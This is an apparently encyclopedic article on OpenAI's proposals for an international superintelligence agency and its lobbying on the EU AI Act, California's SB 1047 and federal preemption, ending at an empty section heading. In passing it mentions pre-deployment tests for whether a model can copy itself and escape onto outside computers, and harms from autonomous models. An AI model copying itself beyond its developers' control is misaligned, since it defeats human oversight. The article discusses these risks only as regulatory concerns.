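# OpenAI's call for an international superintelligence agency and its lobbying on US AI law

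## What OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Since May 2023 its leaders have argued that the world will probably need an international authority over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in most fields. The company has also lobbied on AI legislation during this period, often asking for narrower laws. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was much less supportive of licensing when he testified to the Senate again in 2025, and in 2026 the company renewed its call for international limits. Whether the lobbying contradicts the 2023 proposals depends on their exact terms, which include conditions that are easy to miss.

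Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who left in 2024, signed the 22 May 2023 post calling for an international superintelligence agency. All three had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015. Altman had run Y Combinator, which backs early-stage startups, from 2014 to 2019. By May 2023 the nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in it, and ChatGPT had been out for six months. The company's newest system, GPT-4, was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

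### The nuclear agency and American lawmaking

The three took the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, dates from 1957, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. It is best known for checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the agency and declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors then visit to measure and count the material, and they leave cameras and seals behind. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites.

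The IAEA has far less power than a regulator and cannot fine anyone or close a reactor. If its board finds that a state has broken its agreement, the board reports this to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any response. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises let inspectors into only the civilian facilities they choose. A state can also leave the treaty, as North Korea did when it expelled the inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal the next month. National bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission license power plants, and the IAEA's safety standards are mostly advice for national programmes.

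The nuclear comparison does not cover the division of American lawmaking between Congress and the fifty state legislatures. Where Congress has not acted, a state can usually regulate the companies that do business there. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also pass a statute that bars states from legislating on a subject at all. This is called federal preemption. A federal law may set a minimum standard that states are free to exceed, or it may set a maximum. Congress could in principle bar state rules while putting very little in their place. In 2023 there was no general federal law on AI safety, so a state could write its own.

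### The post of 22 May

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) is under a thousand words long, and its authors called it "initial thinking". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They used "superintelligence" to mean systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which is OpenAI's name for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They argued that because superintelligence might pose an existential risk, governments and companies could not simply react to problems as they came up.

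OpenAI's leaders first proposed coordination among the leading developers and suggested two ways to achieve it. Major governments could set up a single project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree, with the backing of a new organisation, to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. The second idea is more radical, but they gave few details. They specified neither the limit nor a way to measure capability from year to year, and without these nobody could tell whether a company had complied.

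OpenAI's leaders also proposed an international authority. "We are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA", they wrote, and any effort above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would be subject to it. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers deploy their systems, and set how securely they must guard them. They suggested that tracking computing power and energy use could make this practicable. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which are easier to see from outside than software. The authority would focus on existential risk and let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say.

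Most of these proposed powers go beyond the IAEA's. Nuclear inspectors verify where material is, but they do not decide whether a reactor is safe enough to run or how much electricity a utility may sell. An authority that tested AI systems and limited their deployment would make roughly those kinds of decisions about AI. National governments are responsible for guarding nuclear sites, with advice from the IAEA, whereas the new authority could set the level of security itself. It would also cover "any effort" above the threshold, including those by private companies, while the IAEA works through agreements that states have chosen to sign. The yearly limit on growth has no nuclear counterpart. The comparison with the IAEA therefore describes the proposed agency's place in the world better than its powers. OpenAI's leaders did not address the hardest questions, which were how Washington and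 Beijing would come to accept such a body and what it could do to a developer that refused.

The remaining proposal was research into how to make a superintelligence safe, which nobody yet knew how to do. OpenAI's leaders said that their company and others were putting a lot of effort into the problem. They also wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems, with people around the world democratically deciding the limits of AI behaviour. They admitted that they did not know how to design a mechanism for this.

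They closed by explaining why OpenAI was building the technology. They expected enormous benefits, and they thought that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway. This is in slight tension with their proposal, because a body that could hold every leading developer to a yearly limit would need much of the same visibility into data centres, or at least into the largest ones. They may have thought that watching a few big projects was feasible and watching everybody was not, but they did not make that argument.

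One of the two passages that matter most for later disputes is an exemption for less capable models. Under the heading "What's not in scope", "Governance of superintelligence" says that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without the kind of regulation it proposes, including "burdensome mechanisms" such as licences and audits. It describes the risks of 2023's systems as commensurate with those of other internet technologies, and warns against watering down the focus on superintelligence by applying similar standards to technology far below the bar. It does not define the threshold. On a strict reading, the threshold could be as high as superintelligence itself; on a looser one, it covers any project large enough to be heading there. A company that holds this view can oppose a strict law on existing models without contradicting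 itself, and can keep doing so for some time because the threshold was left undefined.

The other passage sets out a sequence in which companies could first voluntarily begin to implement parts of what the agency might one day require, individual countries could implement them next, and the international agency would follow. National rules are therefore a step toward the agency in OpenAI's plan, and nothing in the post suggests that a country should wait for the agency before it legislates. The post refers only to "individual countries", though, and leaves open whether an American state might act before Congress does.

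### Altman before the Senate

Six days earlier, on 16 May, Altman had testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of current AI. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows him going further in conversation than on paper. In his opening statement he said that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. Then Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms, and Altman gave three:

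- a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", can take the licence away, and ensures compliance with safety standards;
- a set of standards built on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers;
- audits by independent experts, so that neither the company nor the agency is the only judge.

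When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed him, Altman agreed that such an agency should "clearly" have the power to put a company out of business. Marcus also supported an agency, but Montgomery did not. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, and to rely on existing regulators.

The written version is milder. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements" above a "crucial threshold of capabilities", along with incentives for full compliance. Registration would require a developer to tell the government about a model, while licensing would let the government refuse it. He also proposed that experts from many organisations develop and regularly update the safety standards, and he asked policymakers to examine intergovernmental oversight, though this part of the statement does not use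 the word "agency".

When Senator Richard Durbin asked how an American agency could deal with systems built abroad, Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent. He conceded that the idea sounded naive but thought it workable because frontier models require a narrow chip supply chain, a limited number of competitive processors, and companies over which the United States has power. He said the United States could set standards first and other countries would need to join. A few minutes later, when Graham raised China, Altman said that it "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization" so long as some set of controls had global effect. The post published the following week is firmer on this point than his testimony.

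Altman proposed licensing for future models rather than those of 2023. He said this most clearly to Senator Mazie Hirono, who could not picture a licensing scheme for such a broad technology. He told her that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time. He repeated this in writing in June. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models", and compared the licences to those in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Licensees might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security. He listed how to define the models and how to spare smaller firms as open questions.

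His other answers make the line somewhat less clear. When Graham asked whether "these tools you're creating" should need a licence, Altman said yes and added that OpenAI had been calling for it. Senator Jon Ossoff asked him where a law might set the threshold. Altman replied that computing power would be the easiest measure, though the figure would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the threshold by capabilities, such as helping to create novel biological agents and persuading or manipulating people. But earlier in the hearing he had named manipulation and persuasion by AI models among his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. A threshold at persuasion might have covered GPT-4 or its immediate successor. He was speaking off the cuff, and said so, but much of the policy depended on a definition he had not settled.

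Altman also rejected the six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 that Marcus and thousands of others had called for in an open letter that spring. He said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to within six months, but he wanted audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training, "not a calendar-clock pause". This position is hard to reconcile with the post's yearly limit on capability growth, unless the difference is that the limit would bind all the leading developers together.

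Preemption came up only in passing, when Senator Marsha Blackburn regretted that Congress had never passed a preemptive law on online privacy. Altman did not ask for preemption at the hearing or in his written statement. While arguing for global coordination, Marcus said that companies would struggle if they had to train separate models because "Missouri and California have different rules".

### The charge that licensing protects incumbents

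Durbin told the witnesses that he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules or the body meant to restrain it. He said that requirements only big companies could meet would keep "the little players" out. Senator Josh Hawley thought that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and preferred to let injured people sue.

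Critics outside the Senate applied the point directly to OpenAI. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* linked the testimony to an internal Google memo, according to which the big companies had no "moat", or lasting advantage, against open-source models. On this reading, Altman was asking Congress to create one. The economist Joshua Gans called a licence requirement "about as classic a restriction on entry as you can get", and said antitrust law could not touch it because the government itself would impose it. In practice, he suggested, a successful startup might have to choose between going through the licensing process and selling itself to a company that already held a licence.

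The investor Bill Gurley made the accusation more personal in a talk that Fortune (2023) reported in September. He said incumbents were running to the government with a negative message about open source "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". Gurley has his own interest here, since venture capitalists fund the startups that would have to apply for licences. But he had some support from inside OpenAI. Fortune also reported that Sutskever, explaining why the company no longer shared its work openly, said openness would become unwise as AI grew more powerful, but that for the moment competition was a more salient reason than safety.

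Altman answered this criticism by pointing to the threshold. He told senators that regulation should focus on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects, though they would still have to comply with some rules. He later added that regulatory capture was bad and that regulators should leave models below the threshold alone. At the hearing he also said he held no equity in OpenAI, which answers a charge of personal greed but does not address concerns about the company's interests.

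The reply works for a small firm that builds modest models. It is weaker for Gans's startup, which grows until it reaches the threshold, and it fails for an open-source project that aims at the frontier. The price of training already keeps nearly everyone out, so a licence may add little, but a newcomer that can raise the money could still be refused a licence or wait two years for one. Altman expected only a small number of companies to train frontier models, and he saw some benefit in that because the government would have fewer companies to watch. Whether or not OpenAI wanted protection from competitors, a licensing agency could have provided it, and that risk is more a reason to design the agency carefully than proof of OpenAI's motive.

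Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, thought instead that the post asked for too little regulation. *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation* (Bryson, 2023) focuses on the exemption for models below the threshold, which she took to imply that AI and software are not products. She called the agenda behind it anti-government and argued that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the systems people already use. Her objection and Gurley's can hardly both describe the proposal's main effect, but they are compatible in one respect, since the exemption covers OpenAI's existing products as well as everyone else's.

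### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The European Union was working on a law that covered such products, the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits some systems and sets mandatory safeguards and legal liabilities for others (Villegas Bravo, 2024, *What does the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Actually Say?*). The strict middle category is called "high risk". On 20 June 2023, Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had worked to keep its models out of that category (2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). He had obtained records from the European Commission under freedom of information rules, and TIME published the main one, a seven-page white paper from September 2022.

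In the paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the model from which ChatGPT descended, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, though customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI made four main requests. First, it wanted to change a draft clause that exempted providers of general-purpose systems if they had ruled out high-risk uses, unless they had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI asked for that exception to be removed, arguing that it would reward companies for not looking for misuse, and proposed instead that providers periodically assess possible misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Second, it opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high risk if their text could pass as human, and preferred to rely on the Act's disclosure rules. Third, it asked that safety updates not trigger a new official assessment. Fourth, it wanted the sections on schools and employment narrowed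 so that drafting a job advertisement or an exam question would not count as high risk, though it accepted that label for the use of AI to make hiring decisions.

These requests are fairly reasonable, and the argument about rewarding ignorance is a good one, but they would have left most of the burden with OpenAI's customers. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who read the paper for Perrigo, summed it up as "trust us to self-regulate". Leufer said OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused when someone proposed making them the legal minimum.

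The company got much of what it wanted. In April, Table.Media's *ChatGPT not a high-risk system* (2023) reported that Parliament's negotiators had deleted the entry that made general-purpose systems high-risk as such. The text that Parliament approved on 14 June also lacked the amendment on human-seeming content. It put a shorter list of duties on "foundation models", including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material, and a spokesperson told Perrigo that OpenAI had supported the new category. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said, "They got what they asked for". It is harder to establish that OpenAI caused the changes, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction and the documents recording OpenAI's requests don't show why legislators agreed.

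OpenAI answered that policymakers had asked for its views in September 2022, that it had commented on the draft as it stood then, and that both the Act and the technology had since changed. The dates partly support this, since the white paper came eight months before Altman's testimony and so does not show that the company argued opposite positions in public and in private at the same time. But OpenAI kept lobbying in 2023, including by demonstrating ChatGPT's safety features to Commission officials in March. In May, the month of the hearing and the post, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the remark and said the company had no plans to leave.

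The white paper is more consistent with the post than TIME's headline suggests. In both, OpenAI resisted heavy rules for the models it was already selling, but the kind of rule it favoured changed. In 2022 the company wanted Brussels to regulate risky uses and spare the underlying model, which is close to what IBM told the Senate. In 2023 Altman wanted an agency to license the model itself if it was powerful enough. OpenAI did say in general terms in the white paper that AGI requires "oversight and governance of AI beyond industry alone", and it asked for a quick way to add new uses to the high-risk list, but it proposed no stricter regime for powerful future systems. A Commission official who knew of an earlier meeting, in June 2022, recalled that OpenAI's staff had worried about overregulation and "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

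## OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 in 2024

By the summer of 2024 Congress had passed nothing like the law Altman had asked for. The closest attempt was California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced to stop frontier models from causing catastrophes. OpenAI came out against the bill the week before the Assembly passed the final version on 28 August. The Senate passed it a day later.

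### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. It would also have applied to a new version of such a model if fine-tuning, meaning further training on new data, took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly a fifth of 10²⁶ operations, so the first OpenAI models covered would probably have been its successors.

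Wiener wanted to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

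The bill required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse and to be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy under its control. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, and publish a version without trade secrets or dangerous details. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything besides training and testing, the developer had to assess the danger and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer could choose its own tests and safeguards, but it had to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply in negligence cases.

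Under the bill, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year from 2026. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, to the state attorney general. The bill also barred developers from silencing or punishing employees and contractors who warned state officials of a violation or an unreasonable risk. According to The Markup (2024), legislators widened these protections on a committee's recommendation in June, shortly after Vox reported on the exit agreements OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign. An OpenAI spokesperson said company policy protected employees' right to raise issues.

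The attorney general could sue a developer for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million minimum, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if a violation had led to death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. But the attorney general could ask a court to halt a violation before anyone was harmed.

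Earlier, stricter drafts of the bill would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and given the state more power to act before any harm occurred. OpenAI's rival Anthropic (2024) objected to both provisions, and in August legislators dropped the division and narrowed the state's enforcement powers. Under the amended bill, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within an existing state agency would approve the rules on thresholds and audits.

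### The bill beside Altman's requests

*Senate Hearing 118-037*, the U.S. Senate's official record of the May 2023 hearing, lets readers compare the bill with what Altman wanted.

| Altman's request in May 2023 | Nearest provision in SB 1047 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A licence for any effort above the threshold, which an agency could take away | None; developers needed no permit, though a court could stop a release | Absent |
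| A new agency to grant licences and ensure compliance | A board to approve rules and guidance, with enforcement by the attorney general in court | Weaker |
| Safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment | A ban on release at an unreasonable risk, but each developer writes its own tests and need not follow state guidance | Weaker |
| Audits by independent experts of whether a model meets the standards | Yearly outside audits of whether the developer complies with the law | Mostly matched |
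| A threshold, preferably of capabilities, with computing power as the easier measure | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, with yearly updates to the operation count from 2027 | Matched his second choice |

SB 1047 was therefore milder than the law Altman had described, mainly because it did not require a licence. Developers would have made the first judgement about whether their models were safe, and the state would have had to seek a remedy in court. Wiener's bill went further in some other respects. It protected whistleblowers, required developers to be able to shut down their models, and made cloud companies check on customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, none of which Altman had asked for. Altman had not proposed financial penalties either, though when Graham asked whether people could sue the makers of harmful AI tools, he said there needed to be "clear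 responsibility by the companies".

In the letter explaining its opposition, OpenAI did not object that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations was too low. That objection would have been consistent with the 2023 post's exemption for less capable models, since a model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations might be only somewhat more capable than GPT-4.

### Jason Kwon's letter

OpenAI (2024) set out its position in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon supported the aim of making companies develop and deploy frontier models safely, and most of his argument was about which level of government should be responsible for that.

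Kwon's first objection concerned national security. The bill addressed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks through the safety protocols, and it made the attorney general and the new board responsible for enforcement and compliance. He thought these risks belonged with federal bodies that had the expertise, such as the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the recently founded US AI Safety Institute. He added that if states competed for the few available experts, the country as a whole would be less well protected. He had a point about expertise, because a state attorney general's office has little experience of judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. But the bill also drew on federal knowledge, since it required developers to consider the institute's guidance and the state's rules for auditors to be consistent with it. The institute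 also had no power to block a release.

Kwon also argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and that the federal government should be the main regulator of AI, as it is for the telephone and the internet. Conflicting state rules do impose costs, as Marcus had told the Senate. But Kwon named no law that conflicted with SB 1047, and no other state had a law on catastrophic risks from AI. The bill also would not have applied where federal law preempted it. His worry makes more sense as a prediction that other states would copy California's bill and each change the details.

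Kwon warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, on the risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Moving would have achieved little, since the bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where the company had its headquarters. Withholding models was a more realistic threat, but carrying it out would have been expensive, and Altman had already made and withdrawn a similar threat over the EU AI Act.

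Kwon's last main argument was that federal leadership would help the United States set global standards and keep its lead over China. He cited Washington's part in international agreements on AI safety, and noted that decisions about open-source models affect export controls, which are a federal matter. This argument is the closest of his to the 2023 post, because only the federal government could negotiate the creation of an international agency. But Kwon did not explain how a California law would hinder such negotiations, and OpenAI's leaders had expected national rules to come before international ones.

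As an alternative to SB 1047, Kwon pointed to three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the AI Safety Institute congressional backing, while the other two concerned researchers' access to AI resources and the training of an AI workforce. As he described them, none would have required developers to test their models or submit to audits. He also praised President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which did contain one binding rule of this kind, requiring developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure Wiener used. He saw a narrower role for the states, which could legislate on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring and help build data centres and power plants.

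Kwon did not mention a licence or a federal agency to grant one. This weakens his case, because if OpenAI still wanted the rules it wanted in 2023, but from Congress instead of California, he had an obvious opportunity to ask for them. He also did not say that OpenAI would support the text of SB 1047 as a federal bill.

### The replies from Wiener and two former employees

Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This is literally wrong, because Kwon had singled out the safety protocols for weapons risks, the attorney general's role and the Board of Frontier Models. But Kwon objected to a state running them, not to what they would require of a developer. He did not call the audits too costly, the shutdown rule unworkable or the penalties too high, so Wiener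 was right about the substance of the rules. Wiener also said that OpenAI had acknowledged the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable", which was an overstatement, since Kwon had supported only "the intent behind some of its provisions".

Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. He said that by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law, leaving its residents without that protection.

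Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders of the technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo of the policy staff, criticized the company's position more harshly. Both had resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), dated 22 August, they told Newsom and the leaders of the legislature that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They quoted a promise by Altman to "aggressively support all regulation". This promise is weak evidence because it comes from a 2015 email to Elon Musk, written before OpenAI existed. Altman's Senate testimony, which they also cited, is stronger evidence.

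Saunders and Kokotajlo argued mainly that OpenAI and other developers had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. SB 1047 would have made the companies show that they were keeping those commitments, and held them to account if they were not. The two gave examples of why this mattered, including a release of GPT-4 in India that they said broke OpenAI's own safety procedures. They also argued that the federal proposals were no substitute, because those proposals did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. Congress could still preempt the California law if it passed its own.

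In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position" and referred the reporter to Kwon's letter (*Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2024). The letter addresses the charge that OpenAI opposed all regulation but not the argument about voluntary commitments. Kwon instead cited those commitments as a sign of federal progress.

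### The other developers and the veto

Google, Meta and the startup investor Y Combinator also opposed the bill. Opponents argued that compliance costs would hurt startups and that fear of liability would discourage companies from releasing open-source models (CalMatters, 2024). The open-source worry had some basis, because developers can't control copies of a model they have published but would still have had to take reasonable care over what others might turn them into. OpenAI, Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill (Ghaffary, 2024). This alliance is some evidence against the accusation that OpenAI wanted regulation to keep startups out. SB 1047 would have burdened OpenAI and a few rivals while exempting almost everyone else, though a licensing requirement would have kept startups out more effectively than anything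 in the bill.

Anthropic is the most useful comparison because it built the same kind of model and would have faced the same duties. On the day of Kwon's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He still disliked the provisions allowing court orders before any harm had occurred, the ambiguous rules for auditors and the short deadline for reporting incidents, but he thought a company like his could manage the burden. He accepted that the federal government might in theory handle national security risks best, but feared that Congress would not act in time. In September, Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also supported the bill.

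Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

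Newsom's reasons for the veto differed from OpenAI's. He disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He thus rejected Kwon's central argument, though the veto gave OpenAI the result it wanted. His complaint about size also conflicts with the 2023 post's exemption for less capable models. He did share the company's concern for innovation, but his message does not show that its lobbying decided the matter.

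Wiener said in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He later introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. By then OpenAI had asked the federal government to shield developers from such state laws.

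## Federal preemption and election money from 2025

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting rule for frontier models. He then told his staff to write an AI Action Plan, and the White House science office invited proposals. OpenAI sent its proposals on 13 March, signed by Christopher Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. Lehane put preemption of state law first, ahead of export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI.

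### A voluntary partnership in exchange for preemption

Lehane (2025) proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between the federal government and AI companies. The Department of Commerce would run it, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute, and would give companies a single "front door" to the government's experts. Companies that joined would keep officials informed about the risks and capabilities of their models, with secure federal sites available for testing. In return they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". His only example of such a regulation was SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed. He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress.

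A company that stayed out would remain subject to state law, so the offer put some pressure on developers to take part. But Lehane described participation as "purely voluntary and optional", and a company could join without passing a test or meeting a standard. The government would coordinate the writing of technical standards for frontier models, but he did not propose making them mandatory. OpenAI had argued in 2024 that the federal government should regulate frontier safety instead of California, yet its proposal included no binding federal rules to replace the state laws it wanted to override.

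Lehane justified preemption partly by citing the number of state bills, "781 and counting" since the start of the year. That figure covers bills on anything to do with AI, most of which would never become law, while the preemption he described would have applied only to rules on the security of frontier models. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how many conflicting safety laws OpenAI faced.

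He also argued that state laws would help China. Because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, he wrote, the laws could burden American developers while Chinese competitors caught up. He took the recent R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that the American lead was narrow. The argument has some force, particularly for models that anyone can download, but it applies equally to federal laws, including the licensing that Altman had asked for in 2023. Altman had responded to the same worry then by pointing to America's power over the chip supply chain, and still asked for rules at home.

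The 2023 exemption for less capable models does not fully explain the change either. Altman had told Senator Hirono that licensing was meant for when AI approached AGI, and Lehane now wrote that the American AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence". If he meant this literally, the time for licensing was close. OpenAI could reply that AGI might still be years away and that Congress could legislate later. But Lehane set no date or capability level at which binding rules would begin, so the protection from state law would also have covered much more powerful systems.

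In foreign policy, he wanted to spread American AI around the world more than he wanted to share control of it. He sorted countries into three tiers for export controls. The United States would deny its AI systems to China and a few countries aligned with it, and would give the easiest access to countries that committed to "democratic AI principles". He also wanted American diplomats to keep representing American companies' interests in bodies that set safety standards. An international inspectorate like the one OpenAI's leaders had proposed in 2023 would need China's acceptance, and trying to win the world market from China would probably make that harder to get.

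### Altman's second Senate hearing

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, almost two years after his first appearance. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened by attacking European regulation and Biden's approach to AI. Altman said that Cruz's remarks had inspired him, and put aside his prepared statement to talk about growing up with the internet. Tech Policy Press published transcripts of both hearings (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*; Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

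| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | Graham asked whether OpenAI's tools "should be licensed". Altman: "Yeah. We've been calling for this." | Cruz asked about "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman: "I think that would be disastrous." |
| Tests before release | Wanted "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed" | Asked about voluntary outside evaluations, called external testing "an important part of our process today" |
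| Safety standards | Wanted a new agency to "ensure compliance with safety standards" | Asked whether the federal standards institute, NIST, needed to set standards: "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." |
| State laws | Did not ask for preemption | Thought a patchwork would be "quite bad" and wanted "one federal framework that is light touch" |

Altman's answers on government approval nearly contradict each other, since a licence is a form of prior approval. The comparison is imperfect because Cruz asked about a heavy-handed process for AI in general, with no threshold, which Altman had never supported. Altman also spent most of his reply on other possible obstacles for American companies, such as limits on training data and a shortage of chips. But he left out the exception for the most powerful systems that he had made repeatedly in 2023, though he could easily have included it.

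Cruz introduced the question with a misleading account of SB 1047, which Altman did not correct. Cruz said the bill had been "overwhelmingly defeated" and would have created a "California DMV for AI model registration", a reference to the state office that registers cars. Both houses had passed the bill before Newsom vetoed it, and the final text did not require developers to register their models or obtain a permit.

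Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, then said that nobody on the committee was proposing European-style approval, and asked Altman whether self-regulation was sufficient. "No, I think some policy is good", Altman answered, but he thought policy could easily go too far. He added that "as I've learned more about how the world works, I'm more afraid" of that. This was the closest he came to explaining his change of position. Many people would find the reason respectable, but he did not say what he had learned or which of his earlier proposals he had given up.

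Altman remained as ambitious about the technology as before. Senator John Fetterman asked him about the singularity, the idea that AI might improve itself until progress becomes too fast for people to follow. Altman expected tools "capable of things that we can't quite wrap our heads around" and recommended humility and some caution. He did not mention an international authority, although the question gave him an obvious opportunity to do so.

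State laws got much more attention than in 2023. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, asked how a patchwork of state laws would affect American competitiveness. Altman said he could hardly see how OpenAI would comply with "50 different sets of regulation". At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a "10 year learning period" on comprehensive state regulation "or some form of federal preemption". Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant but liked the idea of a single federal approach with a "light touch and even playing field".

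Two weeks later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove this moratorium. Altman's answer supports preemption but does not endorse the moratorium. He wanted a federal approach in place of state laws, but the House had offered no new federal rules on AI safety. Lehane's March proposal was narrower than the moratorium, applying only to frontier model security and only to companies that joined the partnership. It had the same weakness, though, because states would lose power before Congress had decided what developers must do.

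### OpenAI and SB 53

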